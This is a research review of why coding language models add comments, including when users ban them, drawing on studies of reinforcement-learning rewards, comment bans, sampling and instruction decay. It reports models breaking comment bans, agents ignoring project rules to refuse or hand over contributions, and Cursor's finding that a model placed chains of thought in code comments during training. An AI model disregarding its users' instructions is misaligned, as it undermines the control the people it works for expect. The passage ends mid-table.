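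Training can also change the commenting habit by accident. Suppose a group has two commented programs and two plain ones, and one of the plain programs has a bug. If a working program scores 1 and a buggy one scores 0, the average reward is 0.75. Both commented programs score 0.25 above average, so training makes them more probable, including their comments. The reward applies to the whole answer, even if the comments had nothing to do with the result.

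In another group, the commented program may fail. If comments are unrelated to correctness, these effects cancel out on average, though a finite training run can still end up with more or fewer comments by chance. If they are related, training will steadily favor whichever style passes more often. DeepSeek trained R1 partly with automatic checks, including tests of code, and the fall in comment share from V3 to R1 suggests that such training can reduce comments. In Fu and colleagues' mathematics runs, compliance with instructions mostly fell when the reward covered only correctness and format, another sign that models can become less likely to follow an instruction the reward ignores.

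Small differences in style can become important if the developer also divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, as standard GRPO does. Suppose four programs all pass, and a style score gives one of them an extra 0.01. Its reward is only 0.0075 above the average, but the standard deviation of the four rewards is about 0.0043, so the program's advantage is 1.73. In a group where three programs pass and one fails, the failing program's advantage is −1.73, so the 0.01 difference in style has as much influence on training as a failed test.

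This calculation shows that a developer could introduce a strong commenting habit with a style score that looks negligible, though it doesn't show that any particular model learned to comment this way.

### What Cursor observed in training

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives direct evidence that comments can increase during reinforcement learning. Cursor built Composer 2, a coding model, by training the open model Kimi K2.5 first on more code and then with reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. It found that the model "would start to leave long chains-of-thought in comments", and gives this as an example of the behaviors it addresses with extra rewards during training.

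This report is one sentence in a long document, gives no figures, and doesn't involve a ban on comments. But it comes from the people who watched the training, and it describes the kind of comment that users suspect is misplaced reasoning. A developer has therefore reported that reinforcement learning can produce such comments in one model, which doesn't show that every reasoning comment has the same origin.

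Cursor doesn't explain why the model reasoned in comments. The cause may be its penalty for long outputs, which covers a weighted combination of thinking tokens, tokens in tool calls, the final message and several other quantities. A coding agent writes files through tool calls, so a comment in a file counts as part of a tool call, not as thinking. If thinking tokens have a higher weight than tokens in tool calls, the model can reduce its penalty by reasoning in comments instead. But Cursor doesn't give the weights, and the model may have learned to reason in comments because it then wrote better code.

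The penalty also grows more slowly as a task gets longer. With *x* as the weighted total and *k* and *q* as settings that control the curve, it is:

```text
penalty           = ((1 + kx)^(1-q) - 1) / (k(1-q))
cost of more text = (1 + kx)^(-q)
```

The second line is the slope of the penalty, or how much each additional unit of *x* adds to it. If *k* is 1 and *q* is 0.5 (values chosen only for illustration), an additional unit adds 1 at the start of a task and 0.1 once *x* reaches 99. This suits Cursor's purpose of getting quick answers to easy requests while allowing more work on hard ones. But it also means that an unnecessary comment late in a long task adds very little to the penalty.

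Cursor took several other steps that affect comments. It rewards coding style and communication as well as correctness. It doesn't divide by the spread of rewards within a group of answers, because doing so greatly exaggerates small differences in behavior when all the answers are equally correct. It also removed GRPO's adjustment for the length of each answer, because it introduces a length bias. Cursor evaluates the quality of the model's comments and separately tests whether the model follows system prompts, user prompts and project rules. Developers can therefore train and measure a model's commenting, and its habits partly reflect whether they did.

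### Coding models that hardly comment

Training for code does not inevitably make models write many comments, since some strong coding models write few. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini has a comment share of only 0.6%. Grok-4.1-Fast has a comment share of 1.4%, and it solved 85.1% of the LiveCodeBench problems, more than almost any other model in Pan and colleagues' data.

These low figures don't show how the developers achieved them. OpenAI may have penalized comments when training Codex-Mini, chosen example answers without them, or never introduced the habit of adding them.

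Comparing releases of the same model is more informative, because a developer is unlikely to repeat all of pretraining within a few months. GPT-4o's comment share rose from 12.3% in May 2024 to 21.5% in August. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 21 points between March and June 2025, mostly by May, while the share of problems it solved rose from 81.5% to 84.3%. Google could evidently cut comments sharply without making the model worse at programming. Even after the drop, half of the tokens in its code were comments.

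## Do comments help a model write correct code?

Training for correct code would favor comments if they made the code more likely to work. They could, because the model writes each line based on everything above it, including its own comments. In Two-Sum, the comment `# Store after the lookup, or a number could pair with itself` works as a short plan if the model writes it before the two lines it describes. A comment placed after the code it describes can't help with that code, though it may help with later lines.

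Whether such plans help depends on how often they are right. Suppose a model solves a problem 50% of the time without comments. With comments, it solves the problem 80% of the time after a right plan and 10% of the time after a wrong one:

```text
P(solved) = P(right plan) × 0.8 + P(wrong plan) × 0.1
```

Comments help a little if 60% of the model's plans are right, in which case it solves the problem 52% of the time. They hurt if only half are right, which lowers the rate to 45%.

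Early studies mostly found that comments help. *Comments as Natural Logic Pivots* (2024) reports that training and prompting models to explain the logic of their code in comments raised pass rates. Prompting for comments also worked better and more consistently than chain-of-thought prompting, especially in smaller models. In *Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving* (2023), models wrote programs to solve math problems. Programs with comments did better than programs without any description, but "self-describing" programs, which rely on meaningful variable names, did better still. A model told not to write comments can still use such names. In Two-Sum, for example, a variable called `complement` carries much of the information in the comment "Check whether the complement is in the map".

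### Test scores under the ban

If a model relies on its comments, banning them should make its code worse. Pan and colleagues measured this in their test of 14 models. The table shows pass@1 with and without the ban, and how far each model's comment share fell. Changes are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks statistically significant ones.

| Model | No ban | With ban | Change in pass@1 | Fall in comment share |
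|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 53.7% | 39.2% | −14.5* | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 59.6% | 46.1% | −13.6* | 30.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 72.5% | 65.6% | −6.9* | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 58.2% | −6.1* | 22.5 |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 22.1% | 20.2% | −1.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 45.3% | 43.5% | −1.8 | 10.7 |
| Mistral-Small | 44.2% | 42.5% | −1.7 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.0% | 35.4% | −1.6 | 6.1 |
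| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 59.8% | 58.3% | −1.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 64.6% | 64.2% | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 85.1% | 84.8% | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 55.9% | 56.3% | +0.4 | 11.7 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 33.4% | 35.4% | +2.0 | 9.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69.1% | 72.5% | +3.4 | 14.3 |

Under the ban, four models did significantly worse, and the other ten showed no significant change. The experiment tested all 14 models under nine policies, including the ban, which made 126 comparisons. About six of these would look significant at the 5% level by chance, so Pan and colleagues used a stricter threshold.

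The test by Pan and colleagues doesn't establish that banning comments improves any model. They write that the ban "lifts" GPT-OSS-120B, and a table in their appendix marks the gain as significant, but their main results table doesn't. Their total of 38 significant results is correct only if this gain is excluded, so the mark in the appendix is probably a mistake.

The four models with significant losses are the four whose comment share fell by more than 20 points. Qwen3-235B-A22B and MiMo-V2-Flash normally comment about as much as GPT-5.4-Nano, but they kept most of their comments under the ban and their scores hardly changed. We would expect this pattern if the missing comments caused the losses. Shorter output alone doesn't explain the losses, because Mistral-Small's programs shrank by 43% without a significant change in its score.

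The ban also forbade explanatory text outside the code, which a model could use for planning too. Three of the other policies help to separate the two effects, because they forbade text outside the program but asked for comments inside it:

| Model | No policy | No comments | Detailed comments before each block | Comment block at the top | Reasoning in inline comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 53.7% | 39.2% | 42.2% | 54.2% | 52.2% |
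| GPT-5.4-Nano | 59.6% | 46.1% | 65.4% | 57.6% | 64.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 72.5% | 65.6% | 72.4% | 66.7% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 58.2% | 65.9% | 70.4% | 60.5% |

Each model matched or beat its usual score under at least one of these three policies, so the missing text outside the code can't fully explain the lower scores. The missing comments are the more likely cause. The evidence is least clear for Gemma-4-E4B, which also did badly when told to write detailed comments. However, that policy also forbade the code fences that the user prompt asked for, and this conflict may have caused some of the failures.

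If software deletes the comments once the program is complete, there is no such loss, because they have already influenced the code.

### Comments borrowed from a stronger model

To find out what makes a comment useful, Pan and colleagues gave comments written by stronger models to four weaker ones: Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3-8B, Seed-Coder-8B and CodeGeeX4-9B. The stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, each solved the LiveCodeBench problems, starting every program with 5 to 15 lines of comments about the approach. The researchers kept only these comments and placed them at the start of a weaker model's answer. The weaker model then continued the answer as if it had written the comments itself.

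| Text at the start of the answer | Average change in pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Comments from a solution that passed the tests | +17.2 points |
| The same comments with their lines shuffled | +11.7 points |
| Random text of the same length | −17.9 points |
| Comments written for a different problem | −20.8 points |

The gain from correct comments ranged from 8.3 to 25.9 points across the 12 pairs of models. In one problem, for example, someone may have held down one key for too long while typing a word, and the program must count the words they could have meant. For "aabbb", the answer is four: "aabbb", "abbb", "aabb" and "aab". On its own, Qwen3-8B multiplied the lengths of the groups of repeated letters, which gives six. With the borrowed comment, which described adding up the possible extra letters in each group and then adding one, it wrote a correct program.

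Comments from solutions that failed the tests made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that correctness matters, because the weaker models could solve few of those problems anyway. In a better test, an AI model took blocks of comments that had already proved helpful and made one central step in each wrong, changing an average of 2.3 of about ten lines. Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% of the problems without borrowed comments, 70.8% with the correct ones and 48.2% with the edited ones. The other three weaker models also lost the gain, scoring within three points of their results without borrowed comments.

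The content of the comments mattered much more than their style. In the two models Pan and colleagues tested for this, rewording the comments or making them sound unsure changed pass@1 by less than 1.5 points, while replacing specific steps with vague descriptions lowered it by 7.0 and 5.3 points. Shuffling the lines preserved 68% of the gain, so the lines seem to work largely as separate hints rather than as an ordered argument.

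Comments written for a different problem mostly hurt results on easy problems, which the models would often have solved without help. The models evidently follow comments even when they are unrelated to the task. This lends some support to DoltHub's view that a stale comment is worse than no comment, although stale comments are usually more accurate than these unrelated ones.

The results were similar but weaker on tasks inside real Java and C# projects. On the Java tasks, correct comments turned 41 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures across the four models. The content of the comments also mattered on the C# tasks, though the models solved few of them. Comments for a different problem turned 16 passes into failures and only 4 failures into passes. In 20 cases, a model solved a C# task with correct comments but not with comments for a different problem, while the reverse happened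 in 2 cases.

Most of the 17.2-point gain came from the stronger model's better programming, so it doesn't measure how much a model gains from its own comments. In the comparison run, Pan and colleagues gave the weaker model the same prompt as the stronger one, which asked for a block of comments at the top. The weaker model was therefore supposed to write comments in that run too, and the main difference between the runs was whose comments it followed.

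### Comments a model writes for itself

The other policies in the 14-model test provide more direct evidence, because each model was asked to write its own comments in various ways. Among the four weaker models, the only significant improvement was Qwen3-8B's gain of 4.4 points when told to write detailed comments. That is about 24% of the 18.1 points it gained on average from correct borrowed comments.

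The 24% figure covers only these small models. Of all 14 models, eight scored significantly higher under at least one policy that asked for comments. GPT-OSS-120B gained 7.2 points when told to explain both what the code does and why, and MiMo-V2-Flash gained the same amount when told to explain why. But nine of the 14 scored significantly lower under at least one such policy. GPT-OSS-120B lost 13.7 points when told to put the comments in a block at the top. So comments can help some models, but the kind that helps varies by model, and the wrong kind can lower scores more than the ban does.

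Asking for a more careful plan didn't work any better. Pan and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B write a structured plan first, either in comments or as a separate answer that they fed back to the model. The changes ranged from −0.6 to +1.9 points, and none was significant.

Models that comment more by default don't solve more problems, as the earlier comparison of Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed. The same is true within most models. For each of the 88 models, Pan and colleagues correlated the share of comments in each program with whether the program passed, and the median correlation was −0.05. This doesn't rule out a benefit, because a model that comments more on hard problems will fail more often on heavily commented programs even if the comments help.

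### Reasoning placed inside the code

A comment can only go on its own line or at the end of a line of code. In *Think Anywhere in Code Generation*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason at any point in a program, even in the middle of a statement. The models put this reasoning between special markers, and software removes it before the program runs.

In their main experiment, they first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 5,000 examples in this format, then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to reward programs that passed their tests. The original model solved an average of 61.0% of problems across four sets of programming problems. GRPO with reasoning only before the code raised this to 68.4%, and the new method raised it to 70.3%. Placing reasoning inside the code added about two points to the much larger gain from reinforcement learning.

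Their results on one of the four sets, from the programming site LeetCode, show more about comments:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original model | 50.6% |
| Reasoning before the code only | 67.3% |
| Reasoning before the code and anywhere inside it | 69.4% |
| Reasoning before the code and between its lines, like comments | 67.2% |
| Reasoning inside the code only | 66.6% |
| As in the third row, but with filler in place of the reasoning inside the code | 67.6% |

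The version that also reasoned between lines of code did no better than the one that reasoned only before the code, so comment-like reasoning seems to have added nothing once this model had a chain of thought. The version that reasoned only inside the code did almost as well, so it may make little difference where the model reasons.

When filler replaced the reasoning inside the code, the model's advantage over reasoning only before the code fell from 2.1 points to 0.3. Most of the small 2.1-point gain therefore seems to come from the content of the reasoning. The filler did not cause the serious harm that random text did in Pan and colleagues' test, perhaps because it appeared where the model had learned to pause and contained nothing misleading.

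Jiang and colleagues don't show that training for correct code leads a model to reason inside it. A tenth of the reward was for following the format, which required at least one block of reasoning inside the program, so training discouraged the model from dropping the blocks even if they were useless. Before any training, the model wrote only 0.31 blocks per LeetCode program when prompted to use the format, compared with about 11 afterwards. Cursor reported that chains of thought appeared in comments during reinforcement learning, which is more direct evidence that training can lead a model to reason inside its code.

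They also report that their method saves tokens, but their figures don't establish this. On LeetCode, they add 22.9 tokens of inline reasoning to 283.0 tokens of reasoning before the code and compare the total with 440.7 for ordinary GRPO. But elsewhere they give 22.9 as the average length of one block of inline reasoning. With 11 blocks per program, the total would be about 540 tokens, more than for ordinary GRPO.

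Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, tested whether comments can replace a chain of thought. They had GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 solve math problems while reasoning only in code, only in comments, in both, freely, or not at all. Without a length limit, reasoning in comments worked as well as free reasoning or better in most cases, so comments can hold a full line of reasoning. On GSM8K, for example, Gemini got 100% with comments and 89% with an ordinary chain of thought.

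When Su and colleagues limited the output to 30% of its usual length, Grok solved 90% of the problems with code alone, 90% with comments alone and 80% with both. The percentages suggest a set of 30 problems, so the difference would be only three problems. The models were also answering math questions, not writing programs for someone else to use, so the results are weak evidence of whether comments improve the code around them.

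### How models represent comments

Researchers can also look for comments in a model's internal state, where each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed (2025), in *Inside Out*, trained simple classifiers to tell from these numbers whether a Java file contained comments. They used three 32-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family: a general model, a coding model and the reasoning model QwQ. With only 15 pairs of files for training, the median accuracy across layers was above 90% for all three. This is not very surprising, since removing a file's comments also removes most of its ordinary English.

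They then shifted the numbers in the direction that the classifier associated with comments, or away from it, while the models translated, completed or revised code. Scores changed by anything from −90% to +67% of their original value, which suggests that the models depend heavily on this representation. But both extremes are weak evidence:

- The 67% increase comes from translating 12 programs into Python. The general model got three right before the shift and five after it.
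- The 90% drop comes from QwQ revising 17 pieces of code. Its similarity to the correct revision fell from 70.6 to 6.9. When the scoring ignored irrelevant text around the code, similarity rose from 72.4 to 82.2, so the shift seems to have made the model surround good code with other text.

On the same revision task, shifting QwQ's numbers toward comments also cut its similarity score by almost 90%. The shift may therefore have disrupted the model in general, and the drop may have had little to do with comments. A comparison with shifts in random directions would have helped to settle this, but Imani and colleagues considered it unnecessary.

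Their experiments also concern comments in the code a model receives, not comments it writes while coding. Code completion is their closest task to writing code, and the effects there were smaller, at most about 22%. The models do represent comments as something distinct, but this doesn't show that they use their own comments as plans.

### Does usefulness explain disobedience?

Models can evidently obey a ban on comments even when it makes their code worse. In the test by Pan and colleagues, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped nearly all their comments and lost six to seven points. Gemma-4-E4B cut its comment share by 88% and GPT-5.4-Nano by 76%, and both lost about 14 points. The models that lost the most were not the ones that obeyed the ban least, which is evidence against the idea that models broke it because they needed their comments.

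Qwen3-235B-A22B and MiMo-V2-Flash, the two models that followed the instruction least, showed no significant drop in correctness. But they kept most of their comments, so this result doesn't show that those were useless. To find out whether the comments help, a researcher would have to stop both models from writing any, for example by blocking comment markers during generation, and run the tests again.

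The usefulness of comments could still affect what a model learns during training. When the reward comes from tests, a penalty for breaking the ban works only if it exceeds the difference in pass rates between programs with and without comments. Going by the results above, that difference is 0.145 for Gemma-4-E4B but only 0.004 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. With a smaller penalty, training would teach the model to ignore the instruction. Any claim that this has happened to a commercial model is conjecture.

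It is also less likely in reasoning models, which can plan in their chain of thought. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 84.4% of the LiveCodeBench problems with a comment share of 0.1%. So when a reasoning model keeps commenting under a ban, the reason is probably not that it lacks another place to plan. However, nobody appears to have measured whether a ban reduces the same model's accuracy less with thinking on than with thinking off.

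## Can sampling, context or conflicting instructions produce the comments?

Some comments may come mainly from sampling, context or conflicting instructions, rather than from their usefulness or from training that rewarded them. The model chooses each token partly by chance, it may copy the style of code it has just read, and another instruction may contradict the ban. A user or researcher can test these causes more easily than the effects of training, by changing the settings and the input.

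### How chance enters

The probabilities from which software picks each token come from scores that the model computes. The softmax formula converts each token's score, *z*, into a probability, where *T* is the temperature:

```text
P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j
```

At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

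Suppose a line of Two-Sum can begin with only two tokens, a `#` or the first token of the next statement. The probability of a comment then depends on the difference between their scores:

| Score of `#` relative to the code token | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lower | 0% | 0.03% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 1 higher | 100% | 88% | 73% | 62% |

Lowering the temperature makes unlikely comments rarer and likely ones more common. A ban on comments has to lower the score of `#`, and at temperature 0 it fails wherever `#` still scores highest.

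Even small probabilities matter in a long file. If each line has an independent 1% chance of starting a comment, a 200-line file will probably contain at least one:

```text
P(at least one comment) = 1 - 0.99^200 = 0.87
```

At the same rate, a seven-line program like Two-Sum would contain a comment only 7% of the time. For 95% of 200-line files to have no comments, the chance of a comment on each line would have to be about 1 in 3,900.

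Each comment becomes part of the text the model continues and makes another comment more likely, so the lines aren't independent. Suppose each line has a 1% chance of a comment until the first one appears, and a 10% chance after that. Then 87% of files still contain a comment, but the average number per file rises from 2 to about 12. If the chance before the first comment is 0.1% instead, the average falls back to about 2, but only 18% of files contain any.

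### Comments at temperature 0

Pan and colleagues ran their ban test at temperature 0, and Qwen3-235B-A22B and MiMo-V2-Flash still had comment shares of 26.6% and 24.6%. Random sampling therefore can't be the main cause of these two models' comments. When they wrote a comment, its first token had the highest score, or very close to it, despite the ban.

A hosted model's output can vary even at temperature 0. The server processes requests from many users together, and the grouping can change how it rounds numbers, which can decide between two tokens with almost equal scores. Pan and colleagues ran both models through a hosting service, so their outputs may have varied in this way. Small differences in early replies can also grow over several turns. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) repeated a scripted conversation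 30 times with Mistral Large 3, a hosted model, at temperature 0. By the fifth turn, the model obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of the runs and broke it in the others.

This variation could change which of Qwen3's programs contain comments, but it can't explain why at least 281 of the 1,055 do, unless the comment and the code had almost equal scores in hundreds of programs.

A test of another kind of ban also suggests that randomness isn't the main problem. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and forbade the model to use that word. He measured how probable the word was without the ban, then compared answers drawn at temperature 1 with answers that always used the most probable token:

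| Probability of the word without the ban | Violations at temperature 1 | Violations without random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 5% | 6% (62 of 1,004 prompts) |
| 80% or more | 44% | 49% (438 of 903 prompts) |

Removing the randomness from sampling didn't reduce violations in either group. Rana's sampling settings excluded the least probable tokens, so the experiment is a poor test of whether models break the instruction by occasionally sampling an unlikely token. The answers were also only one word long, so the experiment couldn't show whether a small risk adds up over hundreds of lines.

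Sampling may still cause stray comments in models that almost always comply. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had a comment share of 0.1% at temperature 0 when comments were banned, and nobody appears to have repeated the test at a higher temperature.

Randomness also makes it hard to learn much from a single session with a coding agent. McMillan (2026) notes in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* that users of Claude Code can't set the seed, the number that would make its random choices repeatable. The same request can therefore produce comments one day and none the next, even if the instructions haven't changed.

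### Commented code in the input

Language models learn to continue patterns. If every function in a file so far has a comment above it, the next one probably will too, and a model trained on such files will give a comment marker a high score just before the next function. Claude Code's instructions now include matching the surrounding comment density, so a model that continues the pattern there is also following an instruction.

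No published experiment appears to have banned comments, given a model the same file with and without its existing comments, and counted the comments it added. McMillan's study provides indirect evidence. In 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6, he tested a rule that required the agent to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the rule, the agent never wrote that comment.

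The marker appeared in 45.1% of functions when the task was to rework an existing sidebar and in 71.3% when it was to build a new dashboard page, though both tasks involved a similar number of functions. The gap could be due to the model imitating the old sidebar code, which presumably contained no markers. But the tasks differed in other ways, and only one of the five tasks mainly involved editing existing code, so McMillan warns against drawing a general conclusion.

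Models don't always copy comments they see. For some of Pan and colleagues' problems, the only line in the answer template was a comment, and several models still wrote almost no comments when told to leave them out.

Imitation may explain some user reports, such as the one from Google AI Studio. It doesn't explain the heavy commenting in Pan and colleagues' test, where the model had no commented program to copy, although the model could imitate its own first comment after writing it.

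### Instructions that lose force in long sessions

A ban given at the start of a session may have less effect an hour later, even if it is still in the model's input. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes this as a common problem. In one example, an agent told to run the tests after every edit does so for the first few turns and then stops.

Gamage measured the effect in a scripted debugging session. In the second turn, the model read a file with eight rules about the form of its replies. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a script checked whether it followed the rules. The results for Mistral Large 3, in the version of the test without added tool descriptions, varied greatly by rule:

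| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions weaken while requirements persist. The data support a narrower conclusion, because several prohibitions barely weakened and some requirements failed. For example, Qwen 3.5 was told to end every reply with a fixed marker but did so in fewer than half of the runs at every length. The effect also depends on the model, since Gemma 4 31B followed all eight rules in every run of this version.

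Mistral's compliance fell most on rules against things that a long technical report would normally contain. Compliance with a ban on comments may fall similarly in a model that comments heavily by default, but Gamage didn't test such a ban. His rules also came from a file the model opened during the conversation, which it may follow less closely than a system prompt.

Gamage attributes the decline to attention but didn't measure it. Another possibility is that each earlier reply with bullet points became an example for the next. The same could happen with code. After one violation, the session contains the model's own commented code, which may influence later replies more than how far back the ban is.

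McMillan found that compliance declined within single coding tasks. With each additional function the agent wrote, the odds that it included the required marker fell by 5.6% on average. At that rate, compliance that started at 80% would drop to about 63% after 15 more functions. But the decline wasn't steady, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall trend. McMillan noticed the pattern while analyzing the data and says that it needs independent replication. Since this rule required a comment, breaking it led to fewer comments, so the result doesn't show that bans on comments weaken in the same way.

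McMillan found that the length of the context file made no detectable difference. Compliance was 60.0% with a file of 25 lines and 64.0% with one of 500, and the rule's position in the file had no clear effect. These results give little reason to blame the length of a file with a few hundred lines, though Anthropic's warning that rules get less attention in long files may be true of much longer ones.

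### Does naming comments make them more likely?

Sourcery's *On the surprising stubbornness of large language models* (2024) makes the common claim that telling a model not to do something draws its attention to the forbidden thing and makes the model more likely to do it. The company wanted its code review tool to suggest updates to outdated docstrings, but the model kept suggesting new ones for functions that had none, despite several attempts to stop it. The post gives no figures, and the failure of a ban doesn't show that the ban made the unwanted suggestions more likely.

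*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim on nine open models. The researchers told each model not to mention a certain word, added as many as 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the word's probability. The probability was generally higher right after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text. But a word can become more probable simply because it appeared recently, so this comparison doesn't show that forbidding the word caused the difference. Some of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, had no training in following instructions, and GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no increase. The researchers also measured only probabilities and didn't check what the models would write.

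Rana's comparison is better because he measured the same prompts with and without the ban. He summarizes the results with this formula, where *P0* is the probability of the word without the ban:

```text
P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 - 2.76 × P0))
```

This gives a violation rate of about 5% when *P0* is close to 0, 17% when it is 0.5 and 45% when it is close to 1. The ban usually helped when the word was already very likely, but it failed much more often than when the word was unlikely.

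Banning the word by name made it more likely in 27% of the prompts where the model broke the rule and in 13% of those where it complied. Some of these increases may have come from adding any sentence to the prompt, because the comparison prompt had no sentence in place of the ban. In most failures, the ban lowered the word's probability, but not by enough. Among prompts where the word was at least 80% likely without the ban, its probability fell by an average of 90 percentage points when the model complied and 19 when it didn't.

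Rana also compared the model's attention to the forbidden word with its attention to the words "Do not". The forbidden word got more attention in 90% of the failures and 93% of the successes, so this result doesn't support the common claim. Successes and failures differed in the last six of the model's 28 layers, where the ban lowered the word's probability in the successes but had little effect in the failures.

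These experiments used a single forbidden word. The instruction "no comments" contains the word "comments" but not the symbol `#`, so making the word more probable wouldn't necessarily make the symbol more probable. Pan and colleagues tested a more relevant instruction, which banned inline comments, block comments and docstrings by name. The average comment share fell in all 14 models, though naming comments may still have increased commenting on some problems.

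Negative wording can make a rule less effective without backfiring. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added a rule about the marker `# @tracked` to the context files of 86 programming tasks. One version told the agent to add the marker to every Python function it added or modified. Another told it never to add or modify a function without the marker. The table shows the share of sessions in which every relevant function had it:

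| Model | Harness | "Add the comment" | "Never ... without the comment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 71.6% | 17.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | qwen-code | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | qwen-code | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The differences for Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS-120B were statistically significant, and the other two were not. Both versions required a comment, so the experiment didn't test bans on comments. The negative version was harder to read because it combined "never" with "without". Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence of each type, so the problem may have been that particular negative sentence.

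Results can also depend heavily on the rule and the setting. GPT-OSS-120B had low scores here, but it almost completely obeyed the ban on comments in Pan and colleagues' single-request test.

### Conflicting instructions

Sometimes the model adds or omits comments because of an instruction the user has never seen, and the user may think their own instruction was the cause. The developer at Big Machine whom Claude Code asked about a contradiction had noticed it was leaving out comments and assumed he had once told it to. According to Claude, the harness had its own instructions about comments.

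In a heavily commented project, Claude Code's newer instruction to match the surrounding code could conflict with a user's ban on comments. How often the model then follows the user is unknown.

McMillan tested a conflict between two context files. CLAUDE.md required a `// @tracked` comment at the start of every function body. In some sessions, he added an AGENTS.md file with the rule "Do not add non-documentation comments inside function bodies" and made sure that Claude Code loaded it. The comment appeared in 63.7% of functions without the conflicting rule and 64.1% with it.

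A user who knew only about AGENTS.md would have seen Claude break a clear ban in almost two thirds of the functions. The instruction to add the marker was more specific than the ban, and it came with a reason, an internal audit system. Either difference may explain why the ban had no effect on the marker. McMillan counted only markers, so the ban may have reduced other comments.

A rule can also conflict with the task. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents in projects whose rules told them to refuse a contribution or hand it over to a person. In the basic test, none of the agents did either, largely because they rarely opened the file with the rules. Even with the rule against contributing quoted to them, three agents complied 0% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 10%. Leaving out comments is a much smaller demand than refusing the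 whole task, so these figures don't predict how often agents break a ban on comments.

### Comments that belong to an edit format

An agent also needs a format for sending its changes to the harness, and some formats use comments. To avoid repeating a long file, the model may write only the changed parts and mark the rest with a placeholder:

```javascript
// ... existing code ...
const total = price * quantity;
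// ... existing code ...
```

Another program then combines these lines with the original file. If the harness requires this format, a model that obeys "no comments" literally may produce an edit that the program can't apply. If the model follows the format, it writes comments that disappear when the merge works. If these comments remain in the file, the model may have used the wrong format or the merge may have failed.

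Other formats have the model quote the old text exactly before giving its replacement. Any comments in the old text then appear in the model's output, so counting comments in the raw output would overstate how many the model added.

### Changing one factor at a time

A researcher can separate these causes by keeping the model, task and ban the same and changing one thing:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
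|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Run at temperature 0 and at the usual temperature | More programs with comments at the usual temperature |
| Existing comments | Remove all comments from the input files | Fewer new comments |
| Long session | Make the same request early and late in a session | More new comments in the late request |
| The model's own earlier comments | Remove them from the earlier turns | Fewer new comments in later turns |
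| Naming comments | Replace the ban with an unrelated sentence of similar length | Fewer comments with the unrelated sentence |
| Harness rule | Remove only that rule from the system prompt | Fewer new comments |
| Edit format | Switch to a format without placeholders | Placeholders disappear but other comments remain |

*Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a related method to study instruction placement. It puts each rule in a system prompt, a project file or a tool description, choosing at random among the places where the rule would make sense.

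These comparisons need many runs. If a change reduces the share of outputs with comments from 20% to 10%, a researcher needs about 200 outputs under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A user who tries a new instruction five times will often see a false improvement, or miss a real one, by chance.

A comparison between models can also change more than one thing by accident. In McMillan's study, Opus 4.7 put the marker on 82.0% of functions, compared with 54.9% for Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.7 needed a newer version of Claude Code, which turned on adaptive thinking by default, so the improvement could have come from the model, the newer Claude Code or adaptive thinking.

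## What reduces unrequested comments, and at what cost?

A user can often get clean code without knowing why the model added comments, because software can delete them afterwards. But this saves no tokens, since the model has already generated the comments, and a simple script can't distinguish useless comments from ones the project needs. Other remedies change the prompt, the reasoning, the choice of tokens or the model.

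### Changing the prompt

The simplest remedy is a more direct instruction. Liang had two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro add a creation date to the items in a to-do app. Both prompts told the model to minimize "prose, comments and empty lines", and the second also included "Be concise":

| Version | Output without "Be concise" | Output with it |
|---|---|---|
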